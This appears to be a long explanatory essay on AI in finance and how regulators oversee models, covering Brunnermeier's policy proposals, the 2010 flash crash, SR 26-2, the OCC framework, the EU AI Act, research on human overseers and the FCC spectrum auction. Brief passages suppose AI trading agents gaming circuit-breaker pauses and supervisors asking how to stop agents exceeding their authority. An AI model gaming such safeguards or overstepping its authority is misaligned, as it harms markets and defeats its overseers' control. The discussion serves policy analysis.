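Suppose a detailed rule requires capital of 2 per cent against assets that a formula classes as safe and 10 per cent against everything else. A bank uses a program to find and buy $1 billion of assets that count as safe but can lose 5 per cent in a bad year. The bank needs only $20 million of capital for them but could lose $50 million. Under a blunt rule of 8 per cent for all assets, it would have $80 million and survive the loss, even if the supervisor never understood the assets.

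A bank whose assets really are safe would also have to find $80 million. Brunnermeier concedes that blunt rules "tax good and bad risk alike" and calls them a retreat. Banks can also game them more crudely, since a bank that needs the same capital for every asset has a reason to choose the riskier ones.

He finds theoretical support in a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know all the options open to a worker, and wants the best guarantee against the worst case, should pay the worker a fixed share of output. The result depends on the assumptions of Carroll's model, so it supports simplicity in general more than any particular capital rule.

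Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whether they would rescue a bank, so that no bank could count on being rescued. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to predict rescues anyway, by finding hidden patterns in a central bank's past decisions. He expects ambiguity to survive only where decisions are genuinely random within announced bounds.

A fund might make a bet that earns $10 million if the central bank steps in and loses $30 million if it does not. The bet is worth making only if the chance of a rescue is above 75 per cent. If the central bank steps in 60 per cent of the time but follows a hidden pattern, a program that has found the pattern can wait to bet until a rescue is nearly certain. If the central bank instead decides at random, with the same 60 per cent chance of stepping in, the bet loses $6 million on average, and more data cannot improve the fund's odds.

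But the governor would have to obey the draw. Brunnermeier himself observes that commitments not to rescue banks have lacked credibility, citing the interventions in 2008 and after Silicon Valley Bank got into trouble in 2023. The governor would find it hard to tell depositors that their bank had failed because of a lottery. If traders expected the governor to ignore an unlucky draw, the lottery would not deter anyone.

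These two proposals conflict somewhat, because strict rules are predictable and Brunnermeier warns that predictability helps the other side. They are compatible if they apply to different decisions. A bank gains little by predicting a capital requirement that it must meet anyway, but anyone who predicts a rescue can profit from it.

Central banks could also rely less on the market by buying longer-term bonds themselves or directing credit, as central banks do in countries where bond markets are thin. This would give officials a larger role in the economy, which Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and many of his counterparts would rather avoid, according to Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026).

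### Keeping a market that people can run

Brunnermeier would divide trading between a venue for fast, AI-dominated orders and another for slow, simple ones. If the AI programs malfunctioned, people could still trade in the slow venue. Trading there would also keep them in practice, since he expects traders who leave everything to AI to lose their skills, just as drivers who rely on satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way.

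In normal times, each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers, so trading would cost more. The slow venue might also get too little business for anyone to keep their skills up. Brunnermeier lists the best way to divide the market as an open research question.

Without such a fallback, he considers a "kill switch" for AI trading largely an illusion. Programs provide most of the market's liquidity (the ready supply of people or machines willing to trade). Switching them off would remove firms' protection against losses and trigger demands for more collateral, just when few people could take over.

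A milder safeguard is to require a person to approve any trade above a certain size. A threshold set too high would let the program make its most important trades unchecked, while one set too low would send approvers so many requests that they approve everything. Even with a well-chosen threshold, approvers can't judge a trade that nobody can explain. They could stop one that was obviously too large, but a fixed limit would do the same. The rule would make someone responsible for the trades without restoring control.

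The most ambitious proposal is that nobody should release an AI model, or a financial product based on one, until the supervisor has a more capable model. Unlike a drug's approval, an AI product's approval becomes less reliable with every update, so the supervisor would have to keep testing the product. Brunnermeier thinks only a supervisor with a model at least as capable could do this properly. It is unclear where the supervisor would get such a model, since the best ones come from a few companies that the rule is meant to restrain. Officials would also have to trust a model they could not understand. Brunnermeier raises the same problem with using panels of AI systems to check other AI systems, and asks who would check the panels.

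His proposed stress test is easier to carry out. Central banks already test whether banks could survive a recession. The new test would simulate a widely used AI model failing, falling under an attacker's control or suddenly becoming unavailable. Supervisors would check whether banks could switch to a rival model or an older one and keep their critical functions running. They would need to know who depends on the model and for what, but they would not need to understand the model itself. The main expense would be keeping the alternatives in working order. Since banks in many countries use the same few models, the test would also need international coordination.

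### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about twenty minutes. No news could account for it, and people struggled to explain what had happened. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

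The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, which the CFTC's chairman summarized in a speech, Gensler (2010), *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*. Traders were already nervous when a large investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor and its broker gave the whole order to a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

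Other traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them among themselves. The regulators' economists called this "hot potato volume". A program that tracked only volume could not distinguish it from a busy market with plenty of buyers. In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the market fell by another 6.4 per cent. By 2:45 p.m. the waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to 1 per cent of their level earlier in the day.

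An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same title by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how it worked. The safeguard paused trading when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day, and prices steadied and began to rise. The safeguard was a blunt rule that could work without anyone knowing why prices were falling.

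The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The program that had sold the 35,000 contracts kept selling during the recovery until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Regulators took almost five months to explain the crash. Five days after it, a CFTC commissioner said that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer (Chilton, 2010, *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*). The staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September (CFTC, 2010, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

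Nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) added another cause when it charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. Sarao later admitted this. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) summarizes the court order, which found that his orders had made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the waiting orders to sell and had contributed to the imbalance in the market.

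Aldrich and his colleagues had already concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the regulators' original account fitted the data but were less sure that the five-second pause had ended the crash. Reports of some trades had been arriving later and later, and the recovery also began just after the system started labelling them as delayed. They could not tell whether the pause, the labels or both had restored confidence.

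Other researchers revised other parts of the explanation. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) offered suggestive evidence that the trades which normally keep prices in line between markets had broken down. Nine years after the crash, researchers were still proposing causes, even though they had detailed records of that day's trading. As Aldrich and his colleagues point out, they lacked the programs' specifications and could not rerun the day. The programs of 2010 were probably also much simpler than the agents Brunnermeier has in mind.

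The crash supports his case for blunt rules more than it supports human approval. People chose the selling program and gave it the entire order. They could easily understand its instructions, but did not foresee what would happen when it interacted with everyone else's programs.

The evidence on separate venues is mixed. Menkveld and Yueshen blame fragmented markets, in which a large seller may have to rely on the buyers in one place. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares five crashes with the price falls that its theory predicted. The 1929 fall was smaller than predicted, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that slower selling and less integrated markets had made the system more resilient. The most important factor may be whether panic can spread between venues faster than buyers can move.

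Brunnermeier also doubts that pauses would work as well against cleverer programs. AI traders might rush to sell as the price approached the trigger, set off a pause to freeze out rivals, or prepare to profit from the auction afterwards. The 2010 selling program could do none of this because it did not take price into account.

### Rajan's case for the existing safeguards

The safeguards Rajan listed, such as capital, collateral, margins and limits on borrowing, already give some protection against traders whose decisions nobody can understand. Suppose a fund borrows $90 million to buy $100 million of bonds, and the lender can seize the bonds if the fund fails to repay. The bonds can lose a tenth of their value before the lender loses anything, whoever or whatever decided to buy them. A limit on borrowing caps the damage the fund can do to others.

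These rules are also blunt, so Rajan and Brunnermeier are closer than they first appear. But the lender has to judge how far prices might fall, usually from past prices. If programs made markets more erratic, margins based on those prices could be too small. Lenders also tend to demand more collateral when prices fall, which can force borrowers to sell and push prices down further.

Rajan was also less worried about coordination. He asked three AI systems to rewrite the first verse of "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly and got three noticeably different results. This is weak evidence about trading, but he and Brunnermeier both cite better evidence from Anand and colleagues. They found that Q-learning programs coordinated more than large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), which behaved variably and unpredictably. The simulations by Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, so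 they may overstate the danger in a market where many traders use language models.

Brunnermeier accepts that variety helps, and suggests that regulators require traders to use different AI designs. Rajan noticed that this conflicts with another of Brunnermeier's proposals, which is to make AI models more interchangeable so that a bank can easily replace one that fails. Interchangeable models would reduce dependence on any single company, but the more alike they are, the more likely they are to make the same mistake at the same time. Rajan thinks such correlated behaviour may be the greatest danger. He gave the example of 1987, when many investors followed portfolio insurance, a strategy that called for selling as prices fell. He also asked whether AI might keep buying while people panicked, and concluded that changes in policy would need more experience and debate.

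### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

The central bankers at Jackson Hole were mostly concerned with nearer problems, according to Reuters, although Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said that papers like Brunnermeier's could help the discussion. By 13 October, supervisors were asking banks practical questions about AI agents. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) drew on six unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted to know:

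- what limits banks place on their AI systems, and what stops agents from exceeding their authority;
- how banks monitor and approve the agents' actions;
- whether banks can track and audit the agents' decisions;
- whether people are still involved in key decisions;
- how banks can shut the systems down.

The questions went to banks of all sizes and focused largely on cybersecurity. They were more about control than explanation, so a bank could answer most of them well without knowing why an agent acts as it does, although an audit of the agent's decisions might show how little anyone knew. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

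European supervisors were paying more attention to recovery. They asked euro zone banks to map where they and their suppliers used AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. This would provide much of the information Brunnermeier's stress test needs, but some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider backup systems entirely separate from their main technology, although such backups are expensive to build and maintain.

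His proposal for a supervisor with a more capable model was much further from being realized. European banks and regulators had complained that year about limited access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had flagged weaknesses in computer systems. They also worried that US banks would get to test the most advanced models first.

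## What bank guidance and EU law ask of people who oversee models

US regulators issued a standard in 2011 for how banks should oversee their models, long before they began asking about AI agents. It followed a financial crisis in which banks had relied on models that underestimated how many loans could go bad together. The European Union set its own standard in the AI Act of 2024. The US regulators concentrate on the experts who review a model, while the EU pays more attention to the person who watches it in use. Both revised their rules in 2026, and both still assume that a competent person can notice when a model is wrong.

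### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers know it by its reference number, SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is effective challenge, which means that informed, objective people look for a model's limitations and get the model changed where necessary.

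Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a personal loan, and refuses anyone whose chance is above 6 per cent. An employee who did not build the model reviews it. According to the guidance, how well she can challenge the model depends on her incentives, competence and influence. If her bonus grows with the number of loans, she has a reason to overlook the model's errors. If she doesn't know enough statistics, she may miss them. And if the head of lending can ignore her report, the errors she finds may go uncorrected.

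The regulators did not think a bank could leave this work to a model's users. Loan officers would probably complain about a model that turned away good customers, but they might keep quiet about one that approved too many bad loans, because users are less likely to challenge results that favour them.

Effective challenge is a practical version of collective understanding. The developers know how they built the model, the loan officers know the customers, and the reviewer needs to understand enough to find the weak points. Brunnermeier's test covers only whether a further detail would change the answer. Effective challenge also requires the reviewer to have influence, because even if she finds such a detail, the bank will go on lending as before unless she can make someone act on it.

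### Checking a credit model

Reviewers rely on three kinds of evidence, which the regulators kept when they revised the guidance.

A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense. If the model is a simple scorecard, which adds and subtracts points for things like income and missed payments, the reviewer can ask for the reason behind each number. Suppose the bank built the scorecard from loans made while interest rates were low. The scorecard ignores whether an applicant has a fixed-rate or variable-rate mortgage, because this made no difference to repayment then. A reviewer who thinks about why people miss payments would see that mortgage type will matter once rates rise.

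Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 300 of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 320 did, its prediction looks accurate. But the reviewer might find that it predicted 60 defaults among the 2,000 self-employed borrowers, and 120 defaulted. Among the other 8,000, it predicted 240 and 200 defaulted. The two errors mostly cancel out in the total. The bank is underestimating the risk of lending to self-employed borrowers and probably refusing good customers among the rest.

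Monitoring means repeating such checks as customers, products and markets change. The bank may start offering loans through an app and attract younger borrowers, or applicants may learn which habits raise their scores, as one would expect from the Lucas critique. Monitoring should eventually reveal any resulting errors, but borrowers may take a year or more to default, and by then the bank will have made many more loans.

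Of the three, only conceptual soundness calls for a theory of why people repay, which the bank needs when conditions change.

### What the US regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance is shorter and leaves more decisions to the banks. The law firm Orrick compared the two versions in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

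| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets of more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods, and mathematical theory alone is no longer enough |
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing in the organization |
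| Independence of validation | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than how the bank organizes the work |

The most important change for understanding is that the agencies now accept other ways to assess conceptual soundness. For some models, they say, interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating the theory. This accommodates machine learning, where a modern credit model may combine thousands of small decision rules that a program found in the data, and nobody can give a reason for each one. An interpretability measure estimates how much each input contributed to an applicant's score. Benchmarking means comparing the model with another one. For example, the reviewer could run the old scorecard on the same applicants and study the cases where the results differ.

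Both methods can uncover mistakes, but they are weakest where a theory would help most. If both models were trained on data from the years of low interest rates, they will give similar scores to applicants with variable-rate mortgages, and both will be wrong. An interpretability measure would correctly show that mortgage type had no influence on the score, but someone would still need a theory to see that it should have. A reviewer can still ask for that theory, but a bank that would rather not provide one now has official support for offering something else.

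The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with SR 26-2 will not bring supervisory criticism, a rule they had already adopted for all their guidance in 2021. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor management of models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that SR 11-7 was also issued only as guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge their models.

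Orrick lists override analysis among the details missing from the new version. In override analysis, a bank records the cases where staff went against a model and checks how they turned out. The omission is unfortunate because these records are one of the few ways to find out whether human judgement improves on a particular model.

### AI that the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents because, as the agencies explain in a footnote, both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still applies to a machine-learning model that only scores applicants. If the bank replaced that model with an agent that questioned applicants and made the decisions, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the agent would probably be harder to understand. The article in American Banker supports removing a framework that didn't fit such systems, but criticizes the regulators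 for not replacing it.

They did promise to ask for information about how banks use AI. The OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said they would do so "in the near future". The request was still only a plan on 12 June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. The FDIC has published a different request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That request mentions AI agents but concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology.

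The OCC, acting alone, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. According to a summary in the National Law Review, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a human reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate a system's actions and to reject, change or stop them. Expertise and authority were already part of effective challenge. Information and capacity matter more when a person has to review individual decisions. A loan officer who must check 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which leaves little time to evaluate them.

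The framework ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's example that a simple agent able to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of four risk tiers. Examiners can also consider whether a bank can trace a decision to reasons good enough for the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse.

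This description of an overseer is more demanding than the one in SR 26-2, but it is not binding on banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

### What the EU asks of an overseer

The AI Act, by contrast, is a law with fines. Its Article 14 concerns high-risk systems, which include those that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Developers must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

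- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

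A loan officer could meet this standard without knowing why the model works. She would need to know that it does badly with self-employed applicants, what a given score means and how to overrule it. These are mostly practical skills for correcting a system, and they may be enough while the model's weaknesses are known. She would be less prepared if a rise in interest rates exposed a weakness nobody had discovered. The Act relies on the developer for much of the work of finding such weaknesses, through separate duties to test accuracy and manage risks.

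Article 4 covers a much wider group: staff who work with AI systems of any risk level. Since February 2025, it had required organizations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lifting this duty from companies and having governments encourage literacy instead. The final amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, kept the duty but weakened it, so organizations must now take measures to "support the development of" AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that strict obligations did not suit every organization and particularly burdened smaller firms.

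The original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, already required organizations to ensure literacy only "to their best extent". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, therefore somewhat overstates the change when it describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. But the new version no longer mentions a sufficient level of literacy, and KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that organizations do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of competence. A bank could comply by offering a course without checking whether anyone had learned to spot a bad credit decision. Article 26 would still require more for overseers of high-risk systems.

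The guide lists no change to the content of Article 14, but the amendments postponed it. It was due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late technical standards, which are supposed to give developers concrete ways to comply. Until those standards exist, developers have little official help in deciding how much an overseer must know to "properly understand" a system.

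According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements will apply to a credit model already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. The exemption gives developers some reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when monitoring suggests they should change it.

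### Whether trained people catch the errors

Several experiments have tested whether people with relevant training notice when a machine is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but the errors still lowered the trained doctors' scores.

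Long experience offers more protection against wrong suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced assessed 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but still only 46 per cent when it was wrong.

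Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting its mistakes, even when the model is simple. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its inputs and its estimate. Participants who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model when it badly mispriced an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

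Evidence from one real workplace is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to start an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. These staff had information besides the score, because they had heard the call and could look up records. A loan officer who sees only the form that the model has already processed has much less independent information, which supports the OCC's emphasis on information.

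An overseer who catches errors can still make decisions worse overall by introducing new ones. Suppose the bank's model makes the wrong decision for 400 of 10,000 applicants. A loan officer reviews every case and corrects half of these errors, but also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,600 correct decisions. She has removed 200 errors and added 288, so the bank would have made 88 fewer errors without her. Her supervisors might never notice, since they would probably remember the 200 errors she corrected.

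Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found in 2024 that losses of this kind are common. Across the 106 experiments they analyzed, people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Many of the experiments used simple tasks and participants without special expertise, so the average may be a poor guide to results in a bank. But the pattern suggests that as models improve, accuracy will become a weaker reason for having people review every decision.

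### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, used findings like these to argue against much of current policy. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. He also thought that such policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official assigned to oversee it.

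An accurate model can also change what its overseers care about. Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in 2021 in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated government decisions. Some decided who should receive a government loan for home improvements. Participants who saw a computed estimate of default risk became more averse to that risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. A government may want to accept some defaults to help people repair their homes. The estimate covered only defaults, and participants who saw it seem to have paid less attention to the other goal, which fits Hayek's warning about measurement.

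Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The Allegheny study counts against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not against this proposal, because the county could present the study as its evidence. A more serious difficulty is that an agency would need people who can design such a test and interpret the results, and it would have to repeat the test when the developer updated the system. The proposal requires less of the official who uses the system and more of her institution, which makes it similar to effective challenge.

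### Accountability for outcomes

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, similarly suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop.

Under this approach, the bank is responsible for its lending whether or not a person reviewed each loan. It can use human review where that improves the results and other methods where it doesn't. The approach also avoids the situation Brunnermeier describes in financial markets, where people have to authorize trades they cannot judge. Britain already has part of this approach in its rules for senior managers, which make named executives responsible for particular areas of a bank and let regulators penalize an executive who failed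 to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members regulate securities markets, combines the two approaches in a toolkit for supervisors that Mondaq summarized. The organization holds firms responsible for their products and services whatever technology they use. It also warns that human overseers may rely too much on AI, and advises firms to consider whether overseers know enough about a system's design and limitations.

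Regulators who hold executives accountable for a model's outcomes still need to understand the model well enough to judge whether the executives took reasonable steps. An executive who approved a credit model without asking how it would behave if interest rates rose might be at fault, but one who asked and received a confident, mistaken answer from capable reviewers probably would not be.

The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its default record covers only the people it lent to, so if the model wrongly turns away self-employed applicants with good prospects, the record will still look excellent, and neither the executive nor the regulator will see anything to correct. A reviewer who can hear an applicant's side might catch some of these mistakes. The bank could also approve a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and see how many repay,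 though it would have to bear the extra defaults.

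## The US broadcast spectrum auction of 2016 and 2017

Bank regulators and the EU both rely on a person who can notice when a model goes wrong. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, could not rely on such a person in the auction it ran from March 2016 to March 2017. Software decided tens of thousands of times whether one more television station would fit on the air, and no official could have checked a difficult case by hand. The commissioners were still accountable for the auction, which raised almost $20 billion and took 145 stations off the air.

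### Fitting stations into fewer channels

Mobile phone companies wanted the upper part of the UHF television band because its signals travel far and pass through walls. Broadcast television was losing viewers, so some stations' frequencies were worth more to phone companies than to the stations. But phone companies needed wide blocks of neighbouring channels, and any station in the middle of a block could have held out for an enormous price, as Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) explain in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*.

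A 2012 law removed this power. It guaranteed every station an interference-free channel, but not necessarily its current one. The FCC could therefore move a station that refused to sell, and make room for it by buying another station in the area. The FCC had to buy enough stations, fit the rest into the remaining channels, and sell the freed frequencies.

The hard part was fitting the stations into the available channels. Suppose four stations have to share two channels. A, B and C are close together, so no two of them can use the same channel. D is farther away and interferes only with C. All 16 ways of assigning the channels fail, because A, B and C need three channels. Buying A would solve the problem, because B and D could then share one channel and C could use the other, but buying D would not help.

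Even in this small puzzle, it is easy to miss that a station can fit. If the FCC has bought A and has already put B on channel 1 and D on channel 2, it can make room for C only by first moving B to channel 2 or D to channel 1.

Assigning channels nationwide involved 2,990 US and Canadian stations and nearly 2.6 million forbidden combinations of stations and channels. Even ten stations can be arranged in about 41 trillion ways on 23 channels, the number of UHF channels left for television after the auction. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Moving one station can also force others to move, so a station in New York could in principle affect one in Los Angeles.

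### The falling-price auction

The FCC bought stations through a reverse auction, in which the buyer's offers fall until enough sellers have dropped out. It worked as follows:

1. The FCC offers every station an opening price. The station either agrees to sell at that price or leaves the auction and keeps broadcasting.
2. For each station still in the auction, the software checks whether it could have a channel alongside all the stations that have left.
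3. If it could, the FCC lowers its price, and the station again chooses whether to stay or leave.
4. If it could not, its price freezes and it becomes a provisional seller at that price.
5. The bidding ends when every station has left, frozen or reached a price of zero.

Suppose the owners of the four stations value them at $20 million (A), $50 million (B), $30 million (C) and $40 million (D). For simplicity, the auction offers all four owners the same price, starting at $90 million, and each owner leaves when the price falls to their station's value.

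| Price | Station that leaves | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | B | A, C and D could each still fit |
| $40 million | D | A could fit, and C could fit if B and D shared a channel |
| $30 million | C | A no longer fits, so its price freezes |

The FCC buys A for $30 million, and the other three stay on the air.

The real prices differed between stations. The FCC multiplied a common clock price, *P*, by a weight for each station, called its broadcast volume:

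φ = 17.253 × √(population × interference count)

The population is the number of people the station reaches without interference, and the interference count reflects how many constraints involve the station. The FCC therefore offered more for stations that were likely to be valuable or would be hard to fit in. The clock started at 900, which gave the station with the largest weight an opening price of $900 million.

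### A solver that could fail safely

The auction needed about 75,000 checks, according to *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020). Newman and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia built SATFC, the program that made them. It turns each check into a long list of statements, such as "station A is on channel 1", and looks for a way to mark each one true or false without breaking a constraint. The team tried 20 existing programs of this kind, chose two, and added techniques of its own. An automatic search then settled many of the program's details, tuning the settings on problems from simulated auctions and putting together eight algorithms to run side by side.

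When the solver finds that a station fits, it produces a list of channel assignments, which anyone with the constraint data can check without knowing how the solver found them. A failure is harder to check because there may be no solution or the solver may have run out of time. The auction treated both cases as if the station did not fit.

In the example, a poor solver might fail to find that C still fits when its price is $40 million. C's price would then freeze, A would leave when its price reached $20 million, and the FCC would pay $40 million for C instead of $30 million for A. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) describes the same risk of the FCC buying a station it did not want or paying too much for one. These mistakes cost money but never leave a station without a channel.

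In simulations, SATFC solved more than 95 per cent of problems within the time allowed. The FCC still had to pause the bidding occasionally because the computations ran late, as Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) report in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*.

### What the designers could prove

The owner of a single station did not have to understand any of this. Milgrom and Segal, who advised the FCC, proved that such an owner does best by staying in the auction while the price exceeds the station's value and leaving once it no longer does.

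The owner of A, for example, values the station at $20 million. If she leaves when the price is $35 million, she gives up any chance of a profit. She loses nothing by staying, since she can still leave whenever the price drops. If she stays when the price falls to $15 million, at best it falls further and she leaves later, and at worst it freezes and she sells at a loss.

The argument relies only on the facts that her price can never rise and that she can leave whenever it falls, so it holds even for an owner who does not understand how the FCC sets prices or does not trust it to follow its own rules. Milgrom and Segal thought this was important because the most likely sellers were hundreds of small broadcasters, few of whom would hire expensive consultants. For these broadcasters, the rules that determined the winners were "barely comprehensible and certainly not computable".

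Economists would usually have chosen a Vickrey auction, in which owners submit sealed bids and each seller's payment depends on how much worse the best overall plan would be without that seller. Honest bidding is also the best strategy in this auction, but to set each price the auctioneer has to compute the value of the best plan with and without the seller and subtract one figure from the other. With 2,000 stations, an error of 1 per cent in either figure would distort the price by the value of 20 average stations.

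Nobody could prove that the falling-price auction would choose the best stations, so the advisers tested it by simulation. They used 202 stations in and around New York, few enough for a computer to find the least valuable set the FCC could have bought. Over five simulations, the stations chosen by the FCC's method were worth 5 per cent more, on average, than that set, but the FCC paid 24 per cent less than it would have in a Vickrey auction. The full national problem was too large for this comparison.

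### Public comment and the interference limit

Milgrom and Segal proposed the design with two other economists, Lawrence Ausubel and Jonathan Levin. The FCC published it in October 2012 as an appendix to its draft rules, so broadcasters and phone companies could comment on it more than three years before the auction. Researchers also studied the fitting problem in public. *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions* (2014) examined which sets of stations could fit together, while the FCC's own studies focused on finding answers fast enough for a live auction. The FCC adopted its rules in 2014, and a federal court upheld them in 2015 after the National Association of Broadcasters challenged them. The FCC also released the interference data and the solver.

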